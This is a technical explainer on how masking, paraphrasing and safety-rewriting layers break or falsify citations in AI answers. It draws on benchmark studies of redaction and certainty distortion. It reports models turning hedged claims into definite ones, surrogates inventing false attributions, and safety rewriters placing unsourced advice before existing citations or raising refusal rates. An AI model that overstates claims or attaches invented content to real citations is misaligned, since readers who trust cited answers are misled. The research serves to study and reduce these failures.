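If nobody updates the stored positions, a program that extracts the words cited to Source B gets "ospital stopped using the drug in June." The citation to Source A, stored as 0 to 77, now includes "The" from the next sentence. An application that inserts each link at the end of its span would put Source A's link between "The" and "hospital". A reader would notice the error and could probably guess where the link belonged.

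With more masks, the error gets bigger and harder to recognize. The shift at any point in the text is a simple sum:

> shift = the total, over all masks before that point, of (length of the original item − length of its label)

Masking a short item can shift the text in the opposite direction. "Bo Li" has only 5 characters, so replacing it with {NAME} makes the text one character longer and cancels part of an earlier shift. The size of the shift also depends on the unit. In a system that counts bytes, as Google's does, masking the accented "María López" causes a shift of 7 instead of 5.

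Suppose the model had included contact details, and had added a third claim from a Source C:

> Maria Lopez (maria.lopez@hospital.example, 100 Main Street, Anytown, USA) wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (Source A) The hospital stopped using the drug in June. (Source B) An inquiry into the deaths will report in March. (Source C)

The filter replaces the name, email address and street address with {NAME}, {EMAIL} and {ADDRESS}. That shortens the text by 5, 21 and 20 characters, or 46 in total. The table compares the old positions with the new text, again without counting the citations themselves.

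| Citation | Stored position | Where its sentence is now | What the stored position now marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0 to 139 | 0 to 93 | Its own sentence and the whole sentence about the hospital |
| Source B | 140 to 184 | 94 to 138 | "n inquiry into the deaths will report in Mar" |
| Source C | 185 to 233 | 139 to 187 | "h." |

The sentence about the hospital is 44 characters long and is followed by a space, so once the shift reaches 45 characters, its citation falls entirely on the next claim. Source B now appears to support a statement about an inquiry that it never mentions, and Source A appears to support the statement about the hospital. The only visible sign of the error is a link in the middle of "March", and an application that moves links to the nearest sentence ending would hide it. Three masks caused the shift here, but a single mask would be enough if it replaced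 a 50-character web address.

### Positions that arrive while the text is still streaming

Many applications display an answer as the model writes it. The citation positions come in the same stream, but they don't always arrive when the text they describe is complete. In a question on AWS's support forum, *Bedrock citations span indices inconsistent during streaming (Agents / RetrieveAndGenerate)*, a developer described receiving text that ended in "dashboar", then a citation for positions 0 to 248, then text that began with "d displays approval requests". The application inserted the link as soon as the citation arrived, which put it inside the word "dashboard". The developer also saw missing links, links that all came at the end, and end positions beyond the length of the text.

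An AWS support engineer replied that the positions refer to the complete answer, even when it arrives in pieces. The engineer advised collecting all the text and citations first, checking that no end position exceeds the length of the text, and only then inserting the links.

The developer didn't mention masking, and streaming alone could explain the misplaced links. But masking can also leave an end position beyond the text, such as position 122 in an answer that now has 117 characters, so someone debugging such an application has to tell the two causes apart. Masking also makes it more necessary to wait for the full answer. If "Maria" arrives in one piece and "Lopez" in the next, a filter that checks each piece separately may miss the name, and the last sentence has no final position until the filter has processed everything before it. But waiting means the user no longer sees the answer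 appear as the model writes it. A compromise would be to show the masked text early and add the links at the end.

### Labels, deletion and invented replacements

A masking layer can replace an item with a label, delete it, or swap it for a surrogate, which is an invented but realistic value.

| Method | The sentence afterwards | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Label | {NAME} wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. | 5 shorter |
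| Deletion | wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. | 12 shorter, counting the space |
| Surrogate | Anna Becker wrote that the drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. | None |

A label shows the reader that something was removed and what kind of item it was. Deletion leaves a broken sentence and doesn't show whether the missing item was a person, a company or a committee. The surrogate reads best and here keeps the citation positions correct, but it is the only one of the three that makes the sentence false. Source A doesn't say that Anna Becker wrote anything, and a reader who sees her name beside a working citation has no reason to doubt that she did.

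Bodea and colleagues found that summaries kept more of their original wording with labels than with surrogates. To create the surrogates, they used Microsoft's detection tool Presidio to replace each item with a label, then had GPT-3.5 fill the labels with invented values. GPT-3.5 was not given the originals, so it had no way to match a person's nationality or keep a date in the right decade. Its instructions included the sample output "Katherine Buckjov was the chief science officer at NASA." Because the person is invented, the sentence makes a false statement about a real organization.

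Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, built a more careful system that runs on an ordinary computer. It groups all mentions of a person and replaces them with the same surrogate throughout a document. A small language model generates names, addresses and dates, and a rule-based program called Faker generates emails, phone numbers and web addresses. The system inserts the new values from the end of the text backwards, so the positions of the items it has yet to replace stay correct. This does not correct citation positions stored elsewhere.

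In one example, the date 11-Jul-1998 becomes 05-Aug-2003. This keeps the format, as intended, but in a cited answer it would give the reader the wrong year with a source attached. An invented web address would be worse than {URL}, because the reader might follow it to an unrelated site. An early version of the system also changed a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name all to "Alice Johnson", one of the examples in the model's prompt. If those three people had each written a different source, the answer would have credited all three sources to the same invented person.

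Surrogates don't reliably solve the position problem either. Sadani and Kumar measured how closely each method preserved the length of 100 synthetic documents, such as tax forms and invoices. On a scale where 1 means no change, their system scored 0.982, labels 0.979 and Faker alone 0.976. These scores correspond to a net change of roughly 18 to 24 characters in a 1,000-character text.

All three methods also left the same share of personal items in the output, 24.9%, because they relied on the same detector. Surrogates may protect privacy better than this figure shows, because a real name that the detector misses is harder to pick out among invented names than among labels. This is a drawback for readers of a cited answer, who can't tell which names are real.

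Surrogates can be useful in training data. Sadani and Kumar trained a program to recognize names and other personal details, then tested it on ordinary text. It scored 0.656 out of 1 when its training data contained Faker's surrogates and zero when the data contained labels. But nobody relies on the facts in training data, whereas people will check some answers against their sources, and labels are the better choice for those answers.

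### What masking does to answers drawn from documents

Bedrock has separate settings for questions and answers, so masking can begin before retrieval. If a user asks "What did Maria Lopez write about the drug?", the search component might receive "What did {NAME} write about the drug?" The system may then find someone else's report and cite it accurately, even though the user asked about Lopez's work.

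In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance models lose when their input is masked. They ran five models on eleven benchmarks, with and without masking. Their tool replaced names with numbered labels, so "London" became "<LOC>-1" wherever it occurred and "Berlin" became "<LOC>-2". Before scoring, they put the original names back into the models' answers, so a model didn't lose marks just for answering with a label.

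Scores typically fell by less than 5 percentage points on benchmarks of school science and common sense. On RGB, the only benchmark in which models answer from retrieved documents, they fell by 22 points for the small model Teuken-7B and 47 for GPT-4o mini. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 30 to 60 points for most models, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers say scores fell more on RGB because its questions depend on particular names and places, which the labels hide.

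They also tested different replacements with GPT-4o mini, and those that kept different items distinct did much better than a uniform "[REDACTED]". Telling the model that the text had been anonymized made no noticeable difference. Bedrock uses the same label, {NAME}, for every person. Numbered labels would add a few characters but keep the people in an answer distinct.

This is indirect evidence about masking a finished answer, because here the text was masked before the models read it, not after they wrote their answers. The models are also old. Still, a person who reads a masked answer, or a later layer that rewrites it, is missing the same information.

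Masking can also improve answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a help-desk assistant at a government agency that answers from past support tickets. Its developers made 64,701 replacements in 81% of the tickets, and the answers improved. Before masking, the assistant sometimes copied a past applicant's details into a new user's answer. With labels in place of those details, it wrote a template for the user to fill in. Unlike the questions in RGB, support questions are about procedures, so the names in old tickets were only a distraction. In other cases a name is part of the claim, as in "Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed."

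The help-desk developers also ran into both kinds of detection error. Their list of usernames didn't cover full names in emails and signatures, and the assistant revealed a technician's name in response to a test question. The developers also had to add a check to stop the software from masking several local organizations whose names were surnames too.

### How often redaction tools miss or remove too much

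Two benchmarks from 2026 with nearly identical names measure these errors on a larger scale. Neither one measures citations.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, marked up 200 documents by hand, from medical notes to server logs. They divided personal information into items that a tool must always mask, such as passwords, and contextual items, for which the right choice depends on who will read the text and why. Their measure, the R-Score, works roughly like this:

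> R-Score = required items masked ÷ (all required items + penalties for masking harmless text + penalties for masking contextual items imprecisely)

If a document has 10 items that must be masked, and a tool completely masks 8 of them plus 2 harmless words in different places, the score is 8 ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.67. Both kinds of error lower the score, so it doesn't show whether a tool masked too little or too much.

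The best of the 35 tools and models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.71. It did well on everyday business documents (0.90) and poorly on logs (0.44), so the average probably understates how well it would do on answers written in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a much smaller model made for this task, averaged 0.58. On 48 of the documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and the pooled decisions of human volunteers scored 0.77. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so current scores may be higher.

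The 85 volunteers in the study masked 89.4% of the required items and wrongly masked about 6% of the harmless stretches of text. They masked 47.7% of contextual items on average, but some people masked nearly all of them and others hardly any. An author's name in a cited answer is a good example of a contextual item. The R-Score is designed not to reward or penalize masking such items. A tool that cleanly masks every contextual name gets the same score as one that leaves them all in place, so a developer can't use the score to choose a tool that preserves attributions.

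*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measures redaction by counting facts instead of characters. It contains 514 texts, most of them emails from the company Enron or from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. Its 187 confidentiality rules determine which facts a tool should hide in each text. A tool's security score is the share of sensitive facts it removes, and its utility score is the share of other facts it keeps. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1.

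| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 36.4% | 82.0% |
| Rewriting once | 68.2% | 55.1% |
| Rewriting twice | 77.0% | 44.4% |

The other ten models show much the same trade-off. Masking removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, mostly because a reader can often work out a masked fact from the words around it. It also removed 15% to 27% of the facts that the tool was supposed to keep. Rewriting removed more of both kinds of fact. When the researchers redacted the texts themselves, their lightest version removed 62.8% of the sensitive facts and kept 85.2% of the others, so there is room for better tools.

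These percentages depend heavily on which model judges whether a reader can still infer a fact. The table uses GPT-4.1-mini, but when GPT-5 judged the same masked texts, masking removed 86.6% of the sensitive facts and kept only 36.8% of the others. GPT-4.1-mini made few mistakes on texts with known answers. It missed 1.45% of the facts that were present and wrongly counted 2.62% of the removed facts as present. That is a reason to prefer its figures, but the ranking of the methods is safer to rely on because it was the same with every judge.

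Jeon and colleagues also checked whether redaction had added facts. In the texts that GPT-4.1 rewrote, 150 of 4,460 statements (3.36%) had no support in the original. They count a replaced name, such as "Alice" for "Patti", as an unsupported statement. By that standard, every surrogate in an answer counts as an error, even if it protects privacy.

Researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to mask an Enron email that recommends Patti Sullivan for an award because she was often at work before 4 AM and the year had included a pipeline explosion. The model replaced the names with "[Redacted]", but it also changed "before 4 AM" to "very early" and the explosion to "significant events". A citation to the original email would still be accurate, but the reader would lose the facts that made the recommendation persuasive. Unlike a filter that only swaps detected items for labels, a language model told to mask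 text can also reword it, so its output needs the same checks as a paraphrase.

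## Paraphrasing and simplifying

A paraphrase can change a claim while leaving its citation in place, and changing a single word, such as "may" or "some", can be enough. The experiments in this section compared rewritten texts with their originals but did not score citations. They therefore show how often a cited claim might change, but don't measure how often the citation would become wrong as a result.

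### How the claim changes while the citation stays

The table shows four errors that a paraphrase could introduce into the invented answer.

| Error | The paraphrase | What the reader would wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped "may" | Maria Lopez wrote that the drug contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (Source A) | Lopez was sure about the drug's role. |
| Lost speaker | The drug may have contributed to two of the 41 deaths. (Source A) | Source A itself takes this view, instead of reporting what one person wrote. |
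| Widened scope | Maria Lopez wrote that the drug may have contributed to the deaths. (Source A) | Lopez suspected the drug in all 41 cases. |
| Merged claims | The hospital stopped using the drug in June because it may have contributed to two deaths. (Sources A and B) | The sources give the hospital's reason. |

In all four cases, the links still open the right documents and the topic is the same. The error in the merged sentence may be the hardest to notice. Source A mentions the two deaths and Source B mentions June, but the causal link implied by "because" is in neither source.

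Real rewrites contain similar errors. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that supporters of the cars "argue that they reduce the rate of accidents". GPT-5 mini removed the supporters and wrote that the cars "promise to reduce crash rates". Another student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars" because the perks don't outweigh the cons. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it removed "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which doesn't support the student's conclusion.

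The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, so some changes to the content were legitimate. But the students revised their own essays using the same comments and stayed much closer to their first drafts. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31–56%, while the students rarely changed the share of any word class by more than 5%. Cutting pronouns can remove the speaker from a claim, as when "I think" or "she wrote" is deleted.

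Scientific paraphrases have the same problems. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a study in which three in four participants "perceived" that alcohol advertisements broke an industry rule. In Claude Haiku 4.5's paraphrase, the participants "identified" the advertisements as violating the rules, which presents their opinion as fact. Another study found that only teenagers who start school at 8:30 or later spend enough time in bed, on average, to get eight hours of sleep. A model paraphrased this to say that only these teenagers typically get enough rest, but people may not sleep for all the time they spend in bed.

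### What an entailment check catches and what it misses

All four errors in the table make the answer's claims stronger than those in its sources, and a good entailment check should catch them. For example, "the drug may have contributed" can be true even if the drug did nothing, so it doesn't entail "the drug contributed", and the paraphrase fails the check.

The check misses the opposite error, weakening a claim, just as it accepts the vague "Somebody wrote". If a layer writes that the hospital "may have stopped" using the drug, Source B still logically entails the sentence, because anything that happened was possible. But most readers would take "may" to mean that nobody is sure. The check also accepts "some patients" where the source has "all patients". The reverse check recommended earlier for anti-copying layers would catch both changes.

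An overall similarity score can't reliably show whether a paraphrase is faithful to its source. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of writing assistants, gives the example "Some studies suggest that vibe coding reduces cognitive load," which a model rewrote as "Vibe coding reduces cognitive load." ("Vibe coding" means programming by describing to a model what the code should do.) The sentences are close enough in meaning that a similarity score can accept the rewrite, even though it leaves out the studies and the uncertainty.

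### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion by comparing how confidently a source and its rewrite express the same claim. If c is the certainty of a text on a scale from 0 to 1, then

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)
>
> certainty distortion = the share of rewrites in which δ is not 0

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. The definition counts both as distortion, so it covers the weakening that entailment misses.

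Scoring the two texts separately doesn't work well in practice. One older program gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the liver matters in a disease. When the researchers changed "suggested" to "strongly support", the score rose only to 0.999. The program scored most sentences so close to the maximum that their scores could barely rise.

Belem and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. They labeled the texts Text A and Text B and did not tell the model which was the source. The model reasoned about the wording of each and chose one of five verdicts, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It then judged the pair again in the opposite order. If both verdicts favored the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the weaker one. If the verdicts contradicted each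 other, they counted the pair as a tie.

They tested an early version of this judge on sentences they had deliberately altered. It recognized 99 of 100 sentences made less certain and 91 of 100 made more certain. It also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, so some of the distortion in the results below may come from the judge.

Next, 129 people each compared 20 pairs of texts from the main experiment, covering 240 pairs in total. They agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore at least as reliable as one person, but people often disagree about whether a text has become more certain.

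*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that annotators often disagreed on whether a reworded scientific claim still meant the same thing. Rewording also shifted the probabilities that models gave when checking the claims against evidence. The shifts remained after the researchers removed rewrites that a simple filter had flagged for changed meaning, although such a filter can't catch every change.

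A paraphrase can lose more than a claim's certainty. In one of Belem and colleagues' examples, the source reports that 242 patients (4.7%) in one group and 95 (1.7%) in another stopped taking a drug because of bleeding. The paraphrase says only that "significantly more patients" stopped in the first group. It omits all four numbers, but the judge recorded a slight fall in certainty.

### How often models change certainty

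The main experiment used 397 one-sentence research findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the research findings as if for the *New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the share of outputs in which certainty changed.

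| Model | Research finding, paraphrased | Research finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

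The researchers suggest that models distort research findings more because their training data includes similar claims, whose familiar phrasing they reproduce, while an X-ray report describes a patient who isn't in that data. The prompts may also explain part of the difference. The prompt for paraphrasing research findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, unlike the prompt for X-ray sentences. Avoiding the source's phrases may well lead a model to replace the hedges too, which is a concern for any layer that removes copied text. The simplification prompt also included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, so the lower distortion rates for simplification don't show that it is safer than paraphrasing.

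Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, for both research findings and X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on research findings but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences. Llama was balanced on research findings but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences.

Models were most likely to raise the certainty of hedged sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano did so in 50–75% of the least certain research findings. For example, where the original finding was that specialty culture and peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in decisions about antibiotics, Claude wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them. Claude and Gemini also raised the certainty of about 20% of the findings that were already confident. Gemini, for example, changed "We show" to "Our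 analysis proves".

Part of the increase in certainty comes from shortening, since hedges take up words. But several models still raised certainty in about half of their news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Journalists also strengthen claims, so the models may have learned to do this from news writing. The dataset includes real news sentences about the same findings, and the judge found changed certainty in 23.9% of them, well below the models' 44.3–75.3%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and different aims, and weren't asked to rewrite a single sentence.

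These rates count even slight changes. When the researchers counted only "clearly" different pairs, the rate for news rewriting fell to 4.3–15.6%, with more increases than decreases for four of the five models. This lower range may be a better guide to how many citations would fail. Changing "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate" probably won't stop a source from supporting a claim, but changing "may be" to "is" will. The rates also depend on the judge. An older program that rates each text separately found changes in 24.7–36.0% of the scientific paraphrases, while GPT-5.4 mini found changes in 37.5–64.0%.

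A layer usually rewrites a whole answer rather than a single sentence. When the same five models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts, between 15.0% and 24.8% of the claims that remained changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In 800 complete findings sections from X-ray reports, only 2.0–5.0% of sentences changed in certainty. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they haven't compared the judge's ratings with people's on longer texts.

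Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found much more damage in medical documents. They marked 9,184 expressions such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 clinical documents and sorted them into five levels, from certainly absent to something to check. Three models then summarized the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned about two in five of the expressions into definite statements.

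The two medical results can both be right because they measure different things. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence in the X-ray findings sections, most of which are plain observations with no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues counted only the expressions marked as uncertain, and shortening a document for a summary makes it more tempting to drop words. Du and colleagues' labels also came from an automatic program that was right about 82% of the time in a human check. For a cited answer, the share of hedged claims that lose their hedge is more useful than an average over all claims, which can look good because few of the claims were uncertain.

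### Larger models and better instructions

Choosing a larger model helps in some cases. Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three companies.

| Model | Research finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 27.0% |
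| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 18.6% |

Larger Claude models distorted the news rewrites less, but size made little difference to their medical paraphrases. The largest GPT model did worse than the mid-sized one on both tasks. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest distortion rates, but it was also the judge and may have favored its own writing. The older program ranked the GPT models in the same order, which makes such bias less likely. The companies have since released newer models, which these results don't cover.

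Clearer instructions help more consistently. Belem and colleagues added three sentences to their prompts for research findings, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." Averaged over the five models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

The instruction about certainty mainly reduced the bias toward stronger claims. With all three sentences in place, the paraphrases raised certainty in 19.4% of cases and lowered it in about 20.7%, compared with 26.7% and 23.9% under the original prompt. On average, the paraphrases no longer sounded more confident than their sources, but about two in five still differed in certainty.

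Other experiments with instructions had similar results. Du and colleagues told models to keep hedged statements hedged, but this did not fully prevent distortion. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of rewritten personal stories, a request to preserve the writer's voice almost eliminated the loss of clauses that describe events, but words that link causes to effects still became less frequent.

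*Same Change, Different Meaning* also had a model rewrite passages, with instructions to keep every fact and qualification and to copy one altered sentence word for word. Despite these instructions, 20 of the 24 rewrites checked contained a possible change of meaning outside that sentence, though the threshold for counting a change as "possible" was low.

It isn't clear why models tend to strengthen claims. Belem and colleagues tested whether models overstate the claims they agree with, and found no meaningful connection. They suggest two other explanations but did not test them. Models may copy the conventions of a genre, such as confident science journalism, or training on human preferences may reward answers that sound decisive. Their experiments covered only English texts from science and medicine, so models may overstate claims at different rates in law or finance, or in languages that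 express doubt in other ways.

### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

An answer may be rewritten several times, for example once to simplify it and again to change its tone. To study this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original source.

Most of the change in research findings came with the first paraphrase, but the claims in X-ray sentences kept getting stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of the X-ray sentences after one pass and in 40% after five. Every model except Llama lowered certainty in fewer than 15%. In one chain of paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Because each step looks small, a check that compares each version only with the previous one might approve them all.

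X-ray sentences may keep changing because they contain more hedges that can be dropped. They had 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the research findings. The researchers point out that the two kinds of text also differ in other ways, so the hedges may not be the cause.

Human communication has a related problem. *Same Change, Different Meaning* cites a 2014 study of news about health research that had found only correlations. When the university's press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, but it suggests that later writers seldom correct earlier errors.

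Rewriting can change a text's facts as well as its certainty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025), small models translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined because slabs had fallen off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, the car was worth "up to £50,000" after two rounds. After 10 rounds, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for being hit by a rock.

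Translation through French, German and Dutch preserved facts much better than translation through Thai. In the hardest test, each round translated the text through four other languages and back to English. After 10 rounds, the score for agreement with the original facts was 0.054 out of 1. The researchers also tested 100 rounds of English-only rephrasing on 30 news texts. These texts lost facts too, and were still losing them at the end.

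The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no real product would rewrite an answer 100 times, so these results are weak evidence of how much damage two or three passes through a current model would do. They do show that later rewrites don't tend to correct earlier errors. Once a rewrite has changed "driver" to "bus", the next one can't recover "driver" unless the model is also given the original.

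The two studies of repeated rewriting had different results for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Mohamed and colleagues found that facts lasted longest when the temperature was close to zero. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at zero than at their normal setting, mostly because models raised certainty more often. Their temperature test used single rewrites, different models and a different task, but a developer who lowers the temperature to protect facts should also check that hedges survive.

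### Rewriting a whole paper

In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (November 2026), Yang and Wang studied programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. They needed rewrites that changed a paper's presentation but not its content, and the study is especially useful because their rules for these rewrites were so strict. In a pilot, they generated 28 rewrites of whole papers using two prompt formats, and none passed the checks. The rewrites had changed hedges, altered claims of novelty, or confused the researchers' aims with their achievements.

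Yang and Wang then switched to rewriting single paragraphs with GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. They told it to keep every number, citation and attribution, and to leave every hedge and intensifier exactly as written, listing examples such as "may", "suggests" and "significantly". But they also asked for a version that "reads more convincingly to reviewers", which may have encouraged stronger claims.

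A program first checked 4,712 rewritten paragraphs for changes to numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables, and 90.9% passed. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then checked whether the claims had kept their meaning, strength, scope and attribution. Only 70.5% of the paragraphs passed both checks. About one in five therefore kept every citation and number but failed GPT-6.1 Sol's check, and a layer that verifies only its citation markers would have approved them.

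The second model also made mistakes. It rejected all 20 errors the researchers had planted, and one researcher found nothing wrong in a random sample of 20 paragraphs it had accepted. But a Claude model rechecked some of its decisions and objected to 30 items the second model had passed. The same researcher reviewed those 30 items and found 13 invalid.

All of the whole-paper rewrites failed, but a single changed hedge was enough to fail an entire paper. If each paragraph had a 70.5% chance of passing and the chances were independent, an answer of three paragraphs would pass about 35% of the time and a text of 10 paragraphs only 3%. A typical paper is much longer, so the pilot doesn't show that models make more errors per paragraph when they rewrite a whole text.

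## Rewriting for safety and removing copied text

Some layers rewrite an answer until it passes a test. A safety layer tests whether the answer breaks a rule, and an anti-copying layer tests whether it repeats too much of a protected text. Neither layer tests whether the sources still support the answer, so a rewrite can pass even if it drops a citation or changes a claim.

### The safety loop

Most safety rewriting follows the same four steps:

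1. A model scores the answer against a set of rules or qualities.
2. If the answer fails, the system turns the scores into feedback on what went wrong.
3. A language model receives the answer and the feedback and writes a new version.
4. The first model scores the new version. The system delivers it if it passes and otherwise repeats the process, up to a limit.

RAIL Guard scores eight qualities from 0 to 10 and rewrites any answer with an overall score below 7, at most three times. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with more specific feedback. A checker measures how closely an answer matches each written policy, such as a ban on instructions for violence, and gives the rewriter the text of the policies that match best. If the answer still fails after the last attempt, the user gets a refusal.

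The rewriter in PolicyMem receives the user's question, the current answer and the violated policies, but no retrieved documents. If it rewords the sentence about Maria Lopez, it can't consult Source A. On a second attempt, it receives its first rewrite instead of the original answer, so it can't recover a detail the first rewrite lost.

The rewriter's training doesn't reward accuracy either. Bei and colleagues had the rewriter produce several versions of each unsafe answer and trained it on the one their checker rated most likely to be safe. They then trained it to prefer versions that passed the check to ones that failed. A vague version that omits names and numbers can do as well as a precise one. They also had other models judge how much legitimate information the finished rewriter preserved, and it was competitive with the alternatives. But they used test answers from safety benchmarks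 and didn't check citations.

### What happened to 426 failing answers

Verma and colleagues ran a larger comparison with RAIL Guard, giving four models 1,200 prompts from six fields, including healthcare, law and programming. Of the 4,276 usable answers, 426 (10.0%) scored below 7, and the researchers tried to repair each of these in three ways. Another model rated usefulness out of 5, and the failing answers averaged 4.70 before any repair.

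| Method | Answers that passed | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The original model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| The original model repairs its answer using feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety model rewrites the answer using feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The safety model fixed nearly everything, but its answers were much less useful and further in meaning from the originals. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, its rewrites averaged 0.758 when compared with the first version, while repairs by the original model averaged 0.872.

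For a cited answer, repair by the original model looks like the better first attempt. It changes less of the text, and in a system that answers from documents, the original model may still have the retrieved passages in its prompt. However, this kind of repair left 169 of the 426 answers below the standard, including 21 that got worse. A developer would still need a stricter rewriter or a refusal for those 169.

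As with paraphrases, similarity is only a rough guide. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) contains an extreme example, from a system that edits unsafe requests instead of answers. The system changes "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" to "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". Eight of the eleven words are the same, but the request is completely different.

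The fall in accountability scores after rewriting is the result most relevant to citations, since accountability includes naming sources. The safety model's instructions required it to respect all eight qualities, so a general instruction of this kind evidently doesn't protect attributions. But the answers had little attribution to lose. Even before rewriting, 92.8% failed on accountability and 93.0% on transparency, which includes citing sources. These rates are unsurprising because the prompts came without documents and didn't ask for citations. The experiment can't show whether rewriting would do more damage to an answer with a link after every claim, or whether the links would make the rewriter more careful.

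Another reason for caution is that Verma and colleagues work for the company that supplies the software. Models also did all the scoring, and GPT-5.2, which scored usefulness, was one of the four models that wrote the answers. Scores from RAIL Guard's quick and thorough scoring methods had a correlation of only 0.456. Of the 426 failing answers, 175 (41%) were responses to programming tasks, where readers rarely need a cited source.

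### Advice without a source

Safety rewriters often add text as well as removing it. In *CR4T*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a rewriter for answers to teenagers. It assigns each question to one of five risk areas, such as self-harm or substance use, each with rules about what to remove and insert. For substance use, the rewriter removes advice about doses and adds health information and encouragement to seek support.

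This may be good for a teenager, but the new sentences have no source. They can also end up in front of an existing citation:

> The hospital stopped using the drug in June. Talk to a doctor before you stop taking it. (Source B)

A reader would reasonably think that Source B contains the medical advice. The rewriter could avoid this by putting its advice in a separate, uncited paragraph at the end.

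CR4T also rewrites refusals. In a test of 2,052 answers from four models, 262 triggered a rewrite, 25 because they were unsafe and 237 because they were refusals. The system turned 177 of the 262 into safe answers that no longer refused to help. A refusal contains no cited claims to preserve, so any facts in the new answer come from the rewriter. In a system that cites documents, it would be better to send the refused question back to the search step and have the main model write a new, cited answer.

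The test also showed an advantage of leaving most answers alone. The table compares rewriting only the flagged answers with rewriting all of them.

| | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.22% | 11.65% |
| Rewriting every answer | 0.73% | 9.11% |
| Rewriting flagged answers only | 0.39% | 3.75% |

For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting everything raised the share of refusals from 17.35% to 24.76%. Every condition produced few unsafe answers (25, 15 and 8), so the difference in refusals is better evidence. An and colleagues didn't measure citations, but the selective method left 1,790 answers (87%) exactly as the main model wrote them, so any citations in those answers would also have been unchanged.

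### Retrieved documents can change the verdict

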